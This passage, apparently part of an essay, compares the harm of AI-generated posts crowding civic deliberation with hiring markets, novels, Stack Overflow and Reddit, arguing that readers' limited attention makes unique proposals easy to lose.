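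Employers bear much of the loss when they choose badly, and they see how the work turns out. Residents who skim a good post share the loss with the whole town and may never notice it. They therefore have less reason than employers to keep reading when it becomes harder to tell which posts are worth the time. Employers can also interview a few applicants, but a council with 500 letters can hardly interview everyone who wrote.

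Crowding matters in deliberation too, because readers' time is limited, but lost sales are a poor measure of the harm. A reader who never finds one good novel can enjoy another, but on the imaginary forum only one post proposed closing the street from ten o'clock, and no other post could replace it. However, forty AI posts that make the same point need only one careful reading if someone groups them first.

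Stack Overflow is the weakest comparison, because a programmer can test an answer by running the code and does not need anyone else to agree. Reddit's discussions of opinions and experiences are closer to deliberation, but people there can comment without reading what others wrote, and a thread can grow by 12% without anyone having to settle on a plan.
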